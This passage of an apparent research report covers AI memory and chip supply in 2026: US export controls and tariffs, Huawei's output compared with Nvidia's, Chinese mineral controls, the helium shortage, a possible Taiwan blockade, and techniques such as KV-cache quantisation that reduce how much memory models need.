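Dutch rules already keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. The main dispute in late 2026 is over a US bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, that would extend the ban to older ones. It would stop the sale and servicing of "chokepoint" tools, including immersion DUV machines. Lawmakers scaled the bill back after its introduction in April but kept a ban on selling ASML's immersion machines anywhere in China (Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*).

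In the past, the United States tightened its own rules first and gave the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. The MATCH Act would give them 150 days, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. After that, the United States would claim authority over Dutch and Japanese tools because they contain American technology, as it did with Korean HBM. A company that kept servicing its machines in China could face fines or lose access to American technology.

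By 9 December, Congress had put the MATCH Act into its annual defence bill (Stan, *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act*, 2026). A vote could come within days, but Senator Ruben Gallego has said the proposal is too broad and may slip to next year (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely ill-advised", and his trade minister went to Washington to lobby against it. Lawmakers have also agreed to add a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

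China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, down from nearly half in some quarters of 2024. Morningstar estimated that a sales ban would put €5 billion to €7 billion of sales at risk but thought ASML could sell most of those machines to other customers instead, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

The servicing ban could do more damage, because Chinese factories already own many of these machines. SK hynix faced a similar threat when Hanmi withdrew its engineers in 2025. Lithography machines may not fail as quickly as Hanmi's bonders, and Chinese engineers have had years to learn how to maintain them. But if CXMT's factories slowed down, the world's supply of ordinary DRAM would shrink during a shortage.

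### Ways around the shortage

Chinese companies have made up for some of the missing chips by renting Nvidia chips abroad, which the November rule now restricts. Others buy HBM on the black market. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker said the black-market price of one unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory. Samsung and SK hynix say they comply with the export rules, and nobody has published reliable figures on how much HBM is sold on the black market.

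Smuggling is too expensive to solve the problem. Epoch AI considers a deliberately extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply it. Huawei's computing output would still reach only 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch puts the cost at over $40 billion, assuming $15 per gigabyte. If the broker's unit is a 36-gigabyte stack, the current price is about $110 per gigabyte, and the same memory would cost roughly $300 billion.

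Huawei's other approach is to connect more chips. Nvidia joins 72 GPUs in one high-speed group, while Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 Ascends and its new Atlas 950 SuperPoD joins up to 8,192. A full SuperPoD has the peak computing speed of about 17 of Nvidia's current Blackwell Ultra racks, but it will probably do less in practice because data moving between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. All 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can communicate at full speed at once.

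Large groups of chips suit some work, particularly running models made of many small "expert" networks that designers can spread across chips. But grouping chips doesn't increase the supply of memory. All the 950DTs in Epoch's 2026 estimate would fill only 39 SuperPoDs.

### How far behind China is

Huawei's output of 880,000 H100-equivalents is just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The figure rises to 6% using the top of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the bottom of its range for Nvidia. If Huawei makes 80% of China's total, all Chinese designers produce about 1.1 million, or 5% of Nvidia's output. Chinese output is an even smaller percentage of the American total, because Google, Amazon and AMD also make accelerators.

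Imports could change this quickly. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100, so the 879,000 chips that BIS approved would add about as much computing power as Huawei's whole 2026 output. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that changes to the export rules could cut the performance gap between restricted and permitted chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

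Chinese chips trail Nvidia's by less in memory bandwidth than in calculating speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the calculating speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth double about every 3.3 years. A four-year delay therefore means a sevenfold disadvantage in calculating speed but only about a 2.3-fold one in bandwidth. The B300 fits this pattern, with 6.75 times the 950DT's peak calculating speed and twice its bandwidth. Chinese chips should therefore compete better at generating text than at training.

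According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but it couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

Chinese models are nevertheless only six to nine months behind American ones, by the estimates that the US senators cited, which is much closer than the hardware figures would suggest. One reason could be that a laboratory needs only enough chips for its own experiments and training runs, not a large share of the world's supply. In an October 2024 interview, Patel said that the best Chinese models seemed to come from a company with 10,000 to 16,000 GPUs, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. China's production figures also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

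A chip shortage would first restrict how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many users they can serve. Published test scores measure neither, so good models don't prove that the companies exaggerate the shortage. The year 2027 will be a better test, because the HBM stockpile will be gone and renting chips abroad will be harder.

### Would slower AI progress let China overtake?

If AI reaches its most important milestones only in the 2030s, China has more time to develop the technology it can't buy. Patel argued in 2024 that China had no difficulty with electricity or construction and could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months, so restricting chips was the main way to control its progress. China's memory supply is also growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 but will have only 11 times as much in 2028, counting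 only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei.

Huawei hopes to get around its lack of EUV by stacking two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its first phone chip of this kind packs 54% more transistors into each square millimetre. Stacking is harder for large AI chips because both layers must work and a larger die is more likely to have a defect. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of all stacked pairs will work. At the same defect density, only about 1% of pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend AI chip for 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack denser circuits in 2028.

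More memory alone won't close the gap, because Nvidia's chips keep improving. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7-fold in 2026 to 9-fold in 2028. Multiplying this by the gap in HBM supply gives a total gap in output of about 200-fold in 2026 and about 100-fold in 2028. Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would then be around 1 million H100-equivalents a year, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

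In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, China's HBM capacity grows 18-fold from the end of 2026 and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would nearly quadruple each year. If it kept up that pace and Nvidia's output kept doubling every year, as it roughly does in Epoch's estimates, Huawei would pass Nvidia around 2035. If Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, Huawei would pass it in 2032.

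Both dates are probably too early, because processor production would become a limit alongside memory. At the 950's computing power per wafer, 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would take roughly 100,000 to 150,000 processor wafers a month. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 a month in 2027 for all its customers. Denser processes and better designs would reduce the number of wafers needed, but SMIC would still have to expand substantially without EUV, and perhaps without new immersion machines.

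## Tariffs, licences and material controls that shrink the world's supply

Most of the memory that US export bans keep from Chinese companies goes to other buyers. Other trade measures can reduce the world's total supply by keeping machines or materials from factories that would otherwise make more chips. By early December 2026, such measures had delayed at least one factory expansion, but none had clearly reduced the world's output of AI chips. The large losses that companies fear would come from measures that governments have so far only threatened or suspended.

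### How a small loss grows

Memory makers have almost no idle factories, so they can't replace output that disappears elsewhere. The loss also falls unevenly, because AI companies have long-term agreements and can outbid most other customers. If supply falls by a fraction d, and AI buyers who normally take a fraction s still get everything they want, then

loss to everyone else = d / (1 − s)

Suppose the world makes 100 units of memory and AI buyers take 50. If output falls by 10% and AI buyers still take 50, the other buyers share 40 units instead of 50, a loss of 20%. If AI buyers took 70%, the share CSIS reported for data centres in 2026, everyone else would lose a third of their supply from the same 10% fall.

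Prices rise by more than supply falls, because a company that needs memory for a product can't easily do without it. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. For small changes,

price rise ≈ d / elasticity

With an elasticity of 0.25, a 10% loss of supply raises prices by about 40% on a straight-line approximation, or by 52% if the elasticity stays at 0.25 as the price climbs. The rise is larger for other buyers if AI buyers pay fixed contract prices and don't cut back at all. The others then have to cut their purchases by 20%, and the price they pay rises by about 80%.

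These are illustrations, and the elasticity of 0.25 is an assumption, though it fits the past year fairly well. Counterpoint's figures imply that the price of DRAM per bit rose to about four and a half times its earlier level. With a constant elasticity of 0.25, the price would rise that much if buyers wanted about 45% more memory at the old price than makers could supply.

### Korean memory factories in China

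Samsung makes NAND storage chips in Xi'an. SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. An industry expert quoted in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박* (권서아, 2026) said these factories make a lot of products, though not the most advanced ones.

Neither company publishes output by site. For years the trade press has put Wuxi at around 40% of SK hynix's DRAM output. If that is still right, and SK hynix makes about 30% of the world's DRAM, Wuxi makes roughly 12% of the world's total. By the formula above, losing all of it would cut supply to buyers outside AI by 24% if AI takes half of all DRAM, or by 40% if AI takes 70%. Nobody has proposed closing Wuxi, but the factory depends on American machines and spare parts, and the US government decides each year what SK hynix may bring in.

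That dependence on yearly decisions is new. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China, it initially exempted foreign-owned factories. In 2025 the Commerce Department called this open-ended exemption a "Biden-era loophole" and replaced it with annual licences that limit quantities, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The department also said it did not intend to license upgrades. The first annual licences cover 2026. On 9 December, 권서아 reported that the companies had yet to receive permission for 2027.

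A licence that keeps a factory running but doesn't let it upgrade reduces supply only slightly at first, but the loss grows each year. DRAM makers get much of their growth by moving to processes that put more bits on each wafer. If every other factory gained 12% a year this way while Wuxi's output stayed flat, world output would be about 1% lower after one year than if Wuxi had kept pace, 2.4% lower after two and 3.5% lower after three. Wuxi would have fallen somewhat behind anyway, because Dutch rules keep EUV machines out of China.

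SK hynix's factory in Dalian, China, is the clearest case so far of a trade rule lowering total output. SK hynix agreed to buy the factory from Intel in 2020 as part of a $9 billion deal, and it wants to fill empty clean-room space there with American tools. The Commerce Department had not formally refused by early November, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told the company he did not want more American tools going to China to upgrade or expand production. The tools can go to another buyer, but the clean-room space can't be moved to memory makers elsewhere, who are short of it.

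The refusal has also affected plans in the United States. SK hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, was preparing to build two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion, and said it needed revenue from an expanded Dalian plant to help pay for them. AsiaOne reported that executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August. Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that Solidigm has since dropped the plan, but the company says only that it has made no final decision.

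The link between Dalian and New York may have been a bargaining position as much as a financial need. SK hynix made an operating profit of $62.8 billion in the third quarter, more than the cost of both plants. The lost capacity would have produced NAND for storage, which data centres also need, but no HBM. NAND supply doesn't limit how many accelerators the industry can build.

Congress seems unlikely to make things worse for the Korean companies. 권서아 reports that the defence bill's version of the MATCH Act, the proposed ban on older chipmaking tools, exempts existing factories whose owners are headquartered outside China and other countries of concern. Samsung and SK hynix would still need their annual licences.

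### American tariffs on chips

The United States has announced several tariffs that sound as if they cover chips and mostly don't.

| Measure | Rate | Status | Treatment of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 232 chip tariff | 25% | In force since January 2026 | Covers some advanced processors, with exceptions that include US data centres |
| Forced-labour tariff | 12.5% | July 2026 | Leaves out the main Korean memory chips |
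| Overcapacity tariff on South Korea | Up to 25% | Proposed in November 2026 | Leaves out semiconductors |
| Wider tariffs on companies that don't build in the US | Up to 300%, depending on the industry | Threatened in December 2026 | Not yet defined |

Section 232 lets the US president tax imports on national-security grounds. The January tariff under this law applies to three categories of data-processing machines and parts, and within them only to logic chips in certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). That description fits AI accelerators but not laptops or memory chips. The tariff has seven exceptions, for repairs, research, startups, the public sector, consumer electronics, civil industrial uses and data centres.

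Almost any accelerator that stays in the United States falls under one of these exemptions. The tariff is most likely to apply to chips that pass through on their way to another country, such as H200s that stop for testing at an American laboratory before going to China. The 25% rate matches the share of the proceeds that the government takes from H200 sales to China.

Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, found that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the United States almost free of the duty in the first half of 2026 under the data-centre exception. The full 25% duty would have come to as much as $36 billion. The Commerce Department was due to report by 1 July on whether to keep the exception, but had published nothing by late August.

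The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimated in June that ending the exception would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. It also expected companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity, or about 9 gigawatts at $50 billion per gigawatt. The association's members would pay the tariff, so its estimates are probably too high. Capacity that moves abroad would still use the chips, so much of the $450 billion would be a loss to the United States but not to the world.

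The other two tariffs come from investigations under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. 김 (2026), in *12.5% 강제노동 관세 피한 반도체…다음 관문은 美 과잉생산 조사*, reported in July that the forced-labour tariff spared Samsung's and SK hynix's main memory products, but that a second investigation, into overcapacity in 16 economies, was still running. In the second, the US Trade Representative criticised South Korea's hold on memory, noting that two companies have more than 70% of the world's DRAM market and 51% of NAND sales. But 안 (2026), in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*, reported that the proposed duty excludes semiconductors because they already come under Section 232. The Section 232 tariff covers only logic chips, so none of the three tariffs currently applies to Korean memory.

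The accusation that South Korea makes too much memory is oddly timed, because memory is in short supply. The complaint is about the industry's long-run concentration, and a tariff on memory during the shortage would mainly raise prices for American buyers.

#### Who would pay

The importer pays a tariff at the border, but who ultimately bears the cost depends on the buyer's and seller's alternatives. If Samsung can sell the same memory at the same price in Europe or Asia, it has no reason to give an American customer a discount, so the customer bears the whole tariff. But American companies buy most of the world's accelerators and the HBM that goes into them. If they all bought less, sellers would struggle to find other buyers at current prices, and with profit margins above 70%, they could afford to charge less. Buyers and sellers would probably share the cost, and the split would depend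 partly on the terms for duties in their long-term contracts.

In either case the factories would keep running, so a tariff on chips affects profits and the location of data centres before it affects how many chips are made. A tariff on chipmaking equipment could reduce output more. Stan notes that the January proclamation explicitly leaves open the possibility of one, along with tariffs on products that contain chips. An EUV machine costs around $340 million on the figures Patel used, so a 25% duty would add about $85 million to the cost of each one that TSMC or Micron installs in an American factory.

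#### Can tariffs bring memory factories to America?

The administration wants companies to move production to the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that companies producing there would not pay tariffs and that others should expect to, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300% after a ceremony at TSMC's Arizona site on 4 December.

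Factories take too long to build for tariffs to relieve the shortage. SK hynix broke ground in August on a $4 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, which will package HBM but not make the DRAM dies. Lee reports that it should start mass production in the second half of 2029, after Trump's term ends that January. A memory factory approved today would open around 2031. Until then, American buyers would have to import whatever memory Micron can't make in the US and pay the tariff on it.

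The two American policies also conflict. One part of the government is pressing SK hynix to build in the United States, while another is withholding the licences that SK hynix made a condition of building there. An industry official told Lee that Korean chipmakers were being "squeezed" between the two aims.

### Chinese DRAM in other markets

CXMT, a Chinese company with about 10% of DRAM revenue, could in principle supply PC and phone makers that are short of memory, but American rules discourage this. The United States has charged a 50% duty on Chinese semiconductors since January 2025, and from December 2027 federal agencies may not buy electronics that contain chips from CXMT, the flash maker YMTC or SMIC. A computer company that sells to the government has good reason to avoid those suppliers well before the deadline. Stan also mentions a draft US ban on Chinese equipment in data centres.

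As long as China uses more DRAM than CXMT makes, these rules mostly change who buys from whom. Suppose the world makes 100 units, CXMT makes 10 of them, and Chinese customers want 30. If CXMT sells everything at home, Chinese customers buy the other 20 from Korea and the United States, leaving 70 for the rest of the world. If CXMT exports 5, Chinese customers buy 25 from abroad, and the rest of the world still gets 70. American buyers who can't use CXMT's chips therefore lose nothing, provided that Chinese buyers can use them.

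Restrictions on CXMT's sales would start to reduce supply if the company outgrew its home market, or if it built less because it might lose foreign customers. For now, restrictions on its equipment limit its output more.

### China's controls on minerals

China's leverage lies in materials. Besides making nearly all the world's gallium, it processes about 90% of the rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to Akimitsu. The amounts that chipmakers need are small, but they need them in many places:

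| Material | Where chipmaking uses it | Rule on exports to the US in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Chips for power supplies and radio, and lasers in optical links | Ban suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Germanium | Layers in some transistors, and optical fibre | Ban suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Superhard materials such as synthetic diamond | Wheels and blades that thin and cut wafers | Ban suspended until 27 January 2027 |
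| Dysprosium and terbium | Strong magnets in motors that position wafers | Licence for each export since April 2025 |
| Yttrium | Coatings that protect the inside of etching machines | Licence for each export since April 2025 |
| Erbium and ytterbium | Lasers and amplifiers for optical fibre | Further controls suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Ordinary processors and DRAM are made of silicon and contain little or no gallium. A gallium shortage would first affect power electronics and the lasers that connect racks in a data centre. The diamond tools affect memory supply more directly, because HBM makers have to grind every die to a small fraction of its original thickness.

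#### What China has done so far

China has used this leverage more than once. Since 2023, its exporters have needed a licence to sell gallium and germanium abroad. In 2024 China barred sales of both metals to American buyers, and Akimitsu reports that gallium then became much more expensive in the rest of the world. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. The delays that followed threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026).

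China's broadest controls, in October 2025, added five more rare earths and, for the first time, covered goods made outside China with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American technology. The Ministry of Commerce said it would decide case by case on exports used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres and below or flash memory with the most layers. Strict enforcement could have given Beijing some control over TSMC's and Samsung's supplies.

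Within weeks, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea, and China suspended these controls for a year. On 9 November 2026 the ministry extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it did the same for the suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

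Neither extension restores free trade. The April 2025 licence requirements for dysprosium, terbium and five other elements remain in force, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes. China also still bans sales of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

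#### What Shenzhen left open

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The talks were warm but ended without changes to tariffs, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. The wider trade truce still expires on 10 January. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

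Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the two sides might negotiate up to the deadline, and that the argument had shifted from tariffs to export controls. China's behaviour in November suggests it would prefer another extension. Three days before the summit, Washington announced its restrictions on Chinese companies renting chips abroad. Beijing expressed "strong dissatisfaction", yet a week later it extended the suspension of the gallium ban.

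A two-month extension does little for a manufacturer that plans a year ahead. It makes sense for manufacturers to buy extra gallium and magnets while exports are open, and this is fairly cheap, since the world uses only on the order of a thousand tonnes of gallium a year. But if they all stockpile at once, they will make the materials scarce.

New suppliers could eventually end the dependence. Akimitsu found that, for every mineral with reported reserves, refining is more concentrated than the reserves themselves. Gallium has no ore of its own and is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, which many countries have. Producers outside China quit because China was cheaper, and the last of them stopped after 2020. Governments could pay for new refineries, but these would take years to build and would need support whenever Chinese prices fell.

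### Helium and the Gulf

The largest interruption to chipmaking materials in 2026 came when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz during its war with Israel and the United States. The closure cut off Qatar's helium, about 30% of the world's supply. Iranian strikes also damaged Qatari infrastructure, according to St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*.

Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers during production because it draws heat away better than other gases and doesn't react with anything. Physicist Moses Chan said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon could also work but might cost 10,000 times as much.

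Taiwan was badly exposed to the shortage because it bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. Export restrictions followed the physical shortage. Russia, another large producer, limited exports in April to protect its own users, and China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, read the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the disruption to last.

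Chip production has nevertheless kept growing. Marketplace found no reports of factory closures by November, although Polar Semiconductor, a small American manufacturer, said that one of its three helium suppliers was rationing deliveries. SK hynix said early in the year that it had diverse suppliers and enough stock. By July the United States, the world's largest helium producer, had become the main source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

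The amplification formula helps explain why, because chipmakers are served first in the helium market. Helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip worth thousands of dollars, so chipmakers such as TSMC can outbid almost any other buyer, including laboratories and party balloon sellers. If chipmakers normally use a quarter of the world's helium and lose none of it, a 30% cut in world supply leaves everyone else with 40% less.

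This protection is limited because liquid helium slowly boils away, so nobody can hold a stock for years, and because the US government sold its own reserve in 2024. In October the Energy Department declared helium a critical material, which opens federal financing to producers. The closed strait also matters for electricity, because Qatar is one of Taiwan's main suppliers of liquefied natural gas, and the island burns gas for a large part of its power. Chip factories would have more trouble replacing that electricity than getting helium from Texas.

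### A blockade of Taiwan

Losing Taiwan's supply would be a far larger shock than any so far. Taiwan makes about 92% of leading-edge logic chips, according to a figure Akimitsu cites, though new factories in Arizona have probably lowered that share a little. A blockade could cut off this supply without damaging any factory, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and many of its chemicals and sends its chips out by air and sea.

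Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a blockade would reduce world output by about 5% in the first year, and that a war would cost around $10 trillion, or 10% of world output. These estimates are rough and predate most of the present AI investment, so the cost from chips alone is likely to be higher now.

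Under the fixed-proportions rule, 8% of the logic allows at most 8% of the accelerators, however much memory is available. In the earlier example, where the world has 20 million accelerators and makes 7 million more each year, output would fall to 560,000 a year, and the stock would grow by 2.8% a year instead of 35%. AI services would continue on the existing chips, but growth in computing power would nearly stop.

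Memory would stop being the bottleneck almost immediately, because SK hynix and Samsung would have HBM but no processors to attach it to. They could move wafers back to ordinary DRAM, but phones and PCs also need processors from TSMC. Micron would lose output too, since it makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan.

The formula for how losses spread also does not work here, because it assumes that other buyers can absorb the whole loss. When 92% of the supply disappears, even the customers served first get very little.

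### Why the losses have been small so far

The table separates what has happened from what companies and governments are worried about.

| Shock | Effect on chip supply by early December 2026 | What has limited it | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licences for Korean factories in China | Expansion in Dalian on hold | Annual licences for existing production | No licences for 2027, or lines that slowly fall behind |
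| US chip tariffs | None visible | Exceptions for data centres, no tariff on Korean memory | An end to the exceptions, or duties on chipmaking tools |
| Chinese mineral controls | Delays in 2025, with no known lasting loss of chips | Suspensions and stocks | Suspensions lapse in January 2027 |
| Helium | Some rationing, no known closures | Stocks, American supply, chipmakers' ability to pay | A closure that outlasts the stocks, or power shortages in Taiwan |
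| Blockade of Taiwan | Has not happened | The cost to every country involved, including China | Loss of most advanced logic |

Stockpiles and substitutes work best against short interruptions. Stockpiles gave chipmakers time to replace Qatari helium with American helium, but larger ones would not fill the empty clean room in Dalian.

Exemptions exist mainly because governments don't want to hurt their own companies. The United States taxed AI chips, then exempted the data centres that use them. China wrote controls that could have disrupted chip production around the world, then suspended them a few weeks later in return for concessions. Chinese factories also need foreign chips, and a collapse in electronics manufacturing would hurt China as much as any other country. This reluctance is evidence that the worst measures are unlikely, but China still imposed the April 2025 licences and the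 United States still refused tools for Dalian.

The same reluctance keeps the threats in place, because a government can still bargain with a measure it has only suspended. It also links the risks. If the truce collapsed in January, China could restore its mineral controls in the same month that the United States raised tariffs and withheld licences for Wuxi. Stocks that would cover any one of these for a few months might not last through all of them at once.

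## How far software and chip design can save memory

AI companies can't open memory factories or lift trade restrictions, but they have made large savings by using memory more efficiently. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek cut its KV cache, the stored record of earlier text, 437-fold per token between its first model and the one it released in September 2026. The shortage has continued anyway. Each method reduces only part of the demand for memory, and companies have used the memory they saved for larger models, longer texts and more users.

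### Capacity, bandwidth and calculation

Memory limits an accelerator when it is too small to hold the model's weights and its users' caches, or when it delivers them too slowly. Some methods help with only one of these problems.

| Method | Capacity | Bandwidth | Calculation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | Saves | Saves | Saves if the chip can calculate in that format | Rounding errors |
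| Shared or compressed attention records | Saves | Saves | Depends on the design | Usually requires training a new model |
| Using part of the weights for each token | No saving | Saves, mostly with few users | Saves | More weights in total |
| Moving idle data to cheaper memory | Saves HBM | No saving | Avoids repeating old work | Delay when the data is needed again |

How much a smaller cache speeds up a model depends on what else the chip has to read. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the upper limit as

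speed-up = (W + K) / (W + K/c)

where W is the weights read at each step, K is the cache read for all users, and c is how many times smaller the cache becomes. For Llama-3-70B with 128,000 tokens of text per user, Singh calculates that shrinking the cache eightfold makes the model 1.25 times faster with one user and 4.8 times faster with 32. Developers can therefore publish very different speed-ups for the same technique without anyone being wrong.

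### Storing numbers with fewer bits

Quantisation means storing each number less precisely. A 4-bit number has at most 16 possible values, so the usual method groups the numbers into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16 numbers. It divides the numbers in each block by a scale chosen to make the largest equal 6, then rounds each result to 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. The scale takes another 8 bits per block, so the format uses 4.5 bits per number in total.

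One unusually large number can cause smaller numbers in its block to round to zero. If the largest is 60, the scale is 10, and every number below 2.5 becomes zero. The keys in a KV cache often contain such outliers. *BitDecoding-FP4* (Du, Ng and colleagues, 2026) mixes the numbers mathematically before rounding, which spreads an outlier over many positions. It also reports that in long reasoning texts, the attention given to each earlier token can be so small that nearly 90% of the blocks of attention weights round to zero. The model then ignores most of what it has written, unless the software rescales the weights before rounding.

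With these corrections, storing the cache at 4 bits reduces quality only slightly. Du and colleagues found that the cache of GLM-4.7, an open model with 355 billion weights, took up 77 GB at 16 bits, 39 GB at 8 bits and 22 GB at 4 bits for a text of 200,000 tokens. The table compares their results with those of *UltraQuant* (2026), *D-Quant* (2026) and *High-accuracy Low-Bit KV-Cache Quantization via Local Distribution Restoration* (Dzikanyanga, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The tests differ, so the quality losses are only roughly comparable.

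| Source | Model | Cache format | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | GLM-4.7 | 8 bits | −1.0 |
| Du and colleagues | GLM-4.7 | 4 bits, corrected | −0.4 |
| Du and colleagues | GLM-4.7 | 4 bits, plain | −4.0 |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 4 bits, plain | −8.5 |
| *UltraQuant* | MiniMax M2.5 | 4 bits | −7.0 on its worst test |
| *D-Quant* | Qwen3-8B | 2.26 bits | −0.8 |
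| Dzikanyanga and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 bit, plain | −36.4 |
| Dzikanyanga and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 bit, repaired | −1.0 |

The method evidently matters more than the number of bits, since a corrected 4-bit cache scored slightly better than an ordinary 8-bit one. Singh calls 8-bit storage "free", which is a little too generous, since it lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 1.5 points. Most of these researchers were testing their own inventions, and the most aggressive formats have mainly been tried on small models. The results at 2 bits also conflict. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) studied models that replace much of the cache with a fixed-size summary of the text. These models worked acceptably with a 4-bit cache, but their accuracy on a reasoning test fell to 3% with a 2-bit one.

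Rounding the weights, the intermediate results and the cache together is riskier. *ReQAT* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models got substantially worse when developers converted all three to 4 bits after training. Training the model with the rounding in place can avoid much of the loss. DeepSeek does this for its 4-bit cache and, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for most of the model's weights.

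### Changing what the model stores

Developers can also shrink the cache by redesigning attention, the part of the model that draws on earlier text. The simplest change is to let several attention heads share one set of keys and values. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) compared three models of about 7 billion weights. LLaMA, which doesn't share them, needed more than 8 GB for 16,000 tokens. Qwen2.5, in which seven heads share each set, fitted 64,000 tokens into less than 4 GB and could still retrieve facts from anywhere in the text. Mistral keeps only the last 4,096 tokens, so its cache stops growing, but it loses facts further back.

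DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention goes further by storing one compressed record of 576 numbers per layer for each token, from which all the heads recover what they need. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a cache of 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 516 for Llama-3.1-405B.

The table shows how these savings combine for Qwen3-235B, the model whose cache took up 19 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. It has 94 layers and stores 1,024 numbers per layer for each token. The last column assumes a B300 with 288 GB of memory, of which the model's 8-bit weights occupy 235 GB.

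| Version of the cache | Bytes per token | 100,000 tokens | Conversations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 94 × 1,024 × 2 = 192,512 | 19.3 GB | 2 |
| Half precision, 8 bits | 94 × 1,024 × 1 = 96,256 | 9.6 GB | 5 |
| NVFP4, 4.5 bits | 94 × 1,024 × 0.5625 = 54,144 | 5.4 GB | 9 |
| Compressed attention, 16 bits | 94 × 576 × 2 = 108,288 | 10.8 GB | 4 |
| Compressed attention, 8 bits | 94 × 576 × 1 = 54,144 | 5.4 GB | 9 |

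Compressed attention saves only 44% here because Qwen3 already shares its keys and values among many heads. Savings from different papers therefore can't be multiplied. Alibaba would have to retrain Qwen3 to use compressed attention, whereas anyone running the model can change its precision.

If the weights were also cut to 4.5 bits, they would take 132 GB, and the same chip would have room for 28 conversations, 14 times the original number. The data read per token for a single user would fall from 41 GB to about 18 GB, which would raise the speed limit only 2.3-fold, from about 190 tokens per second to 450.

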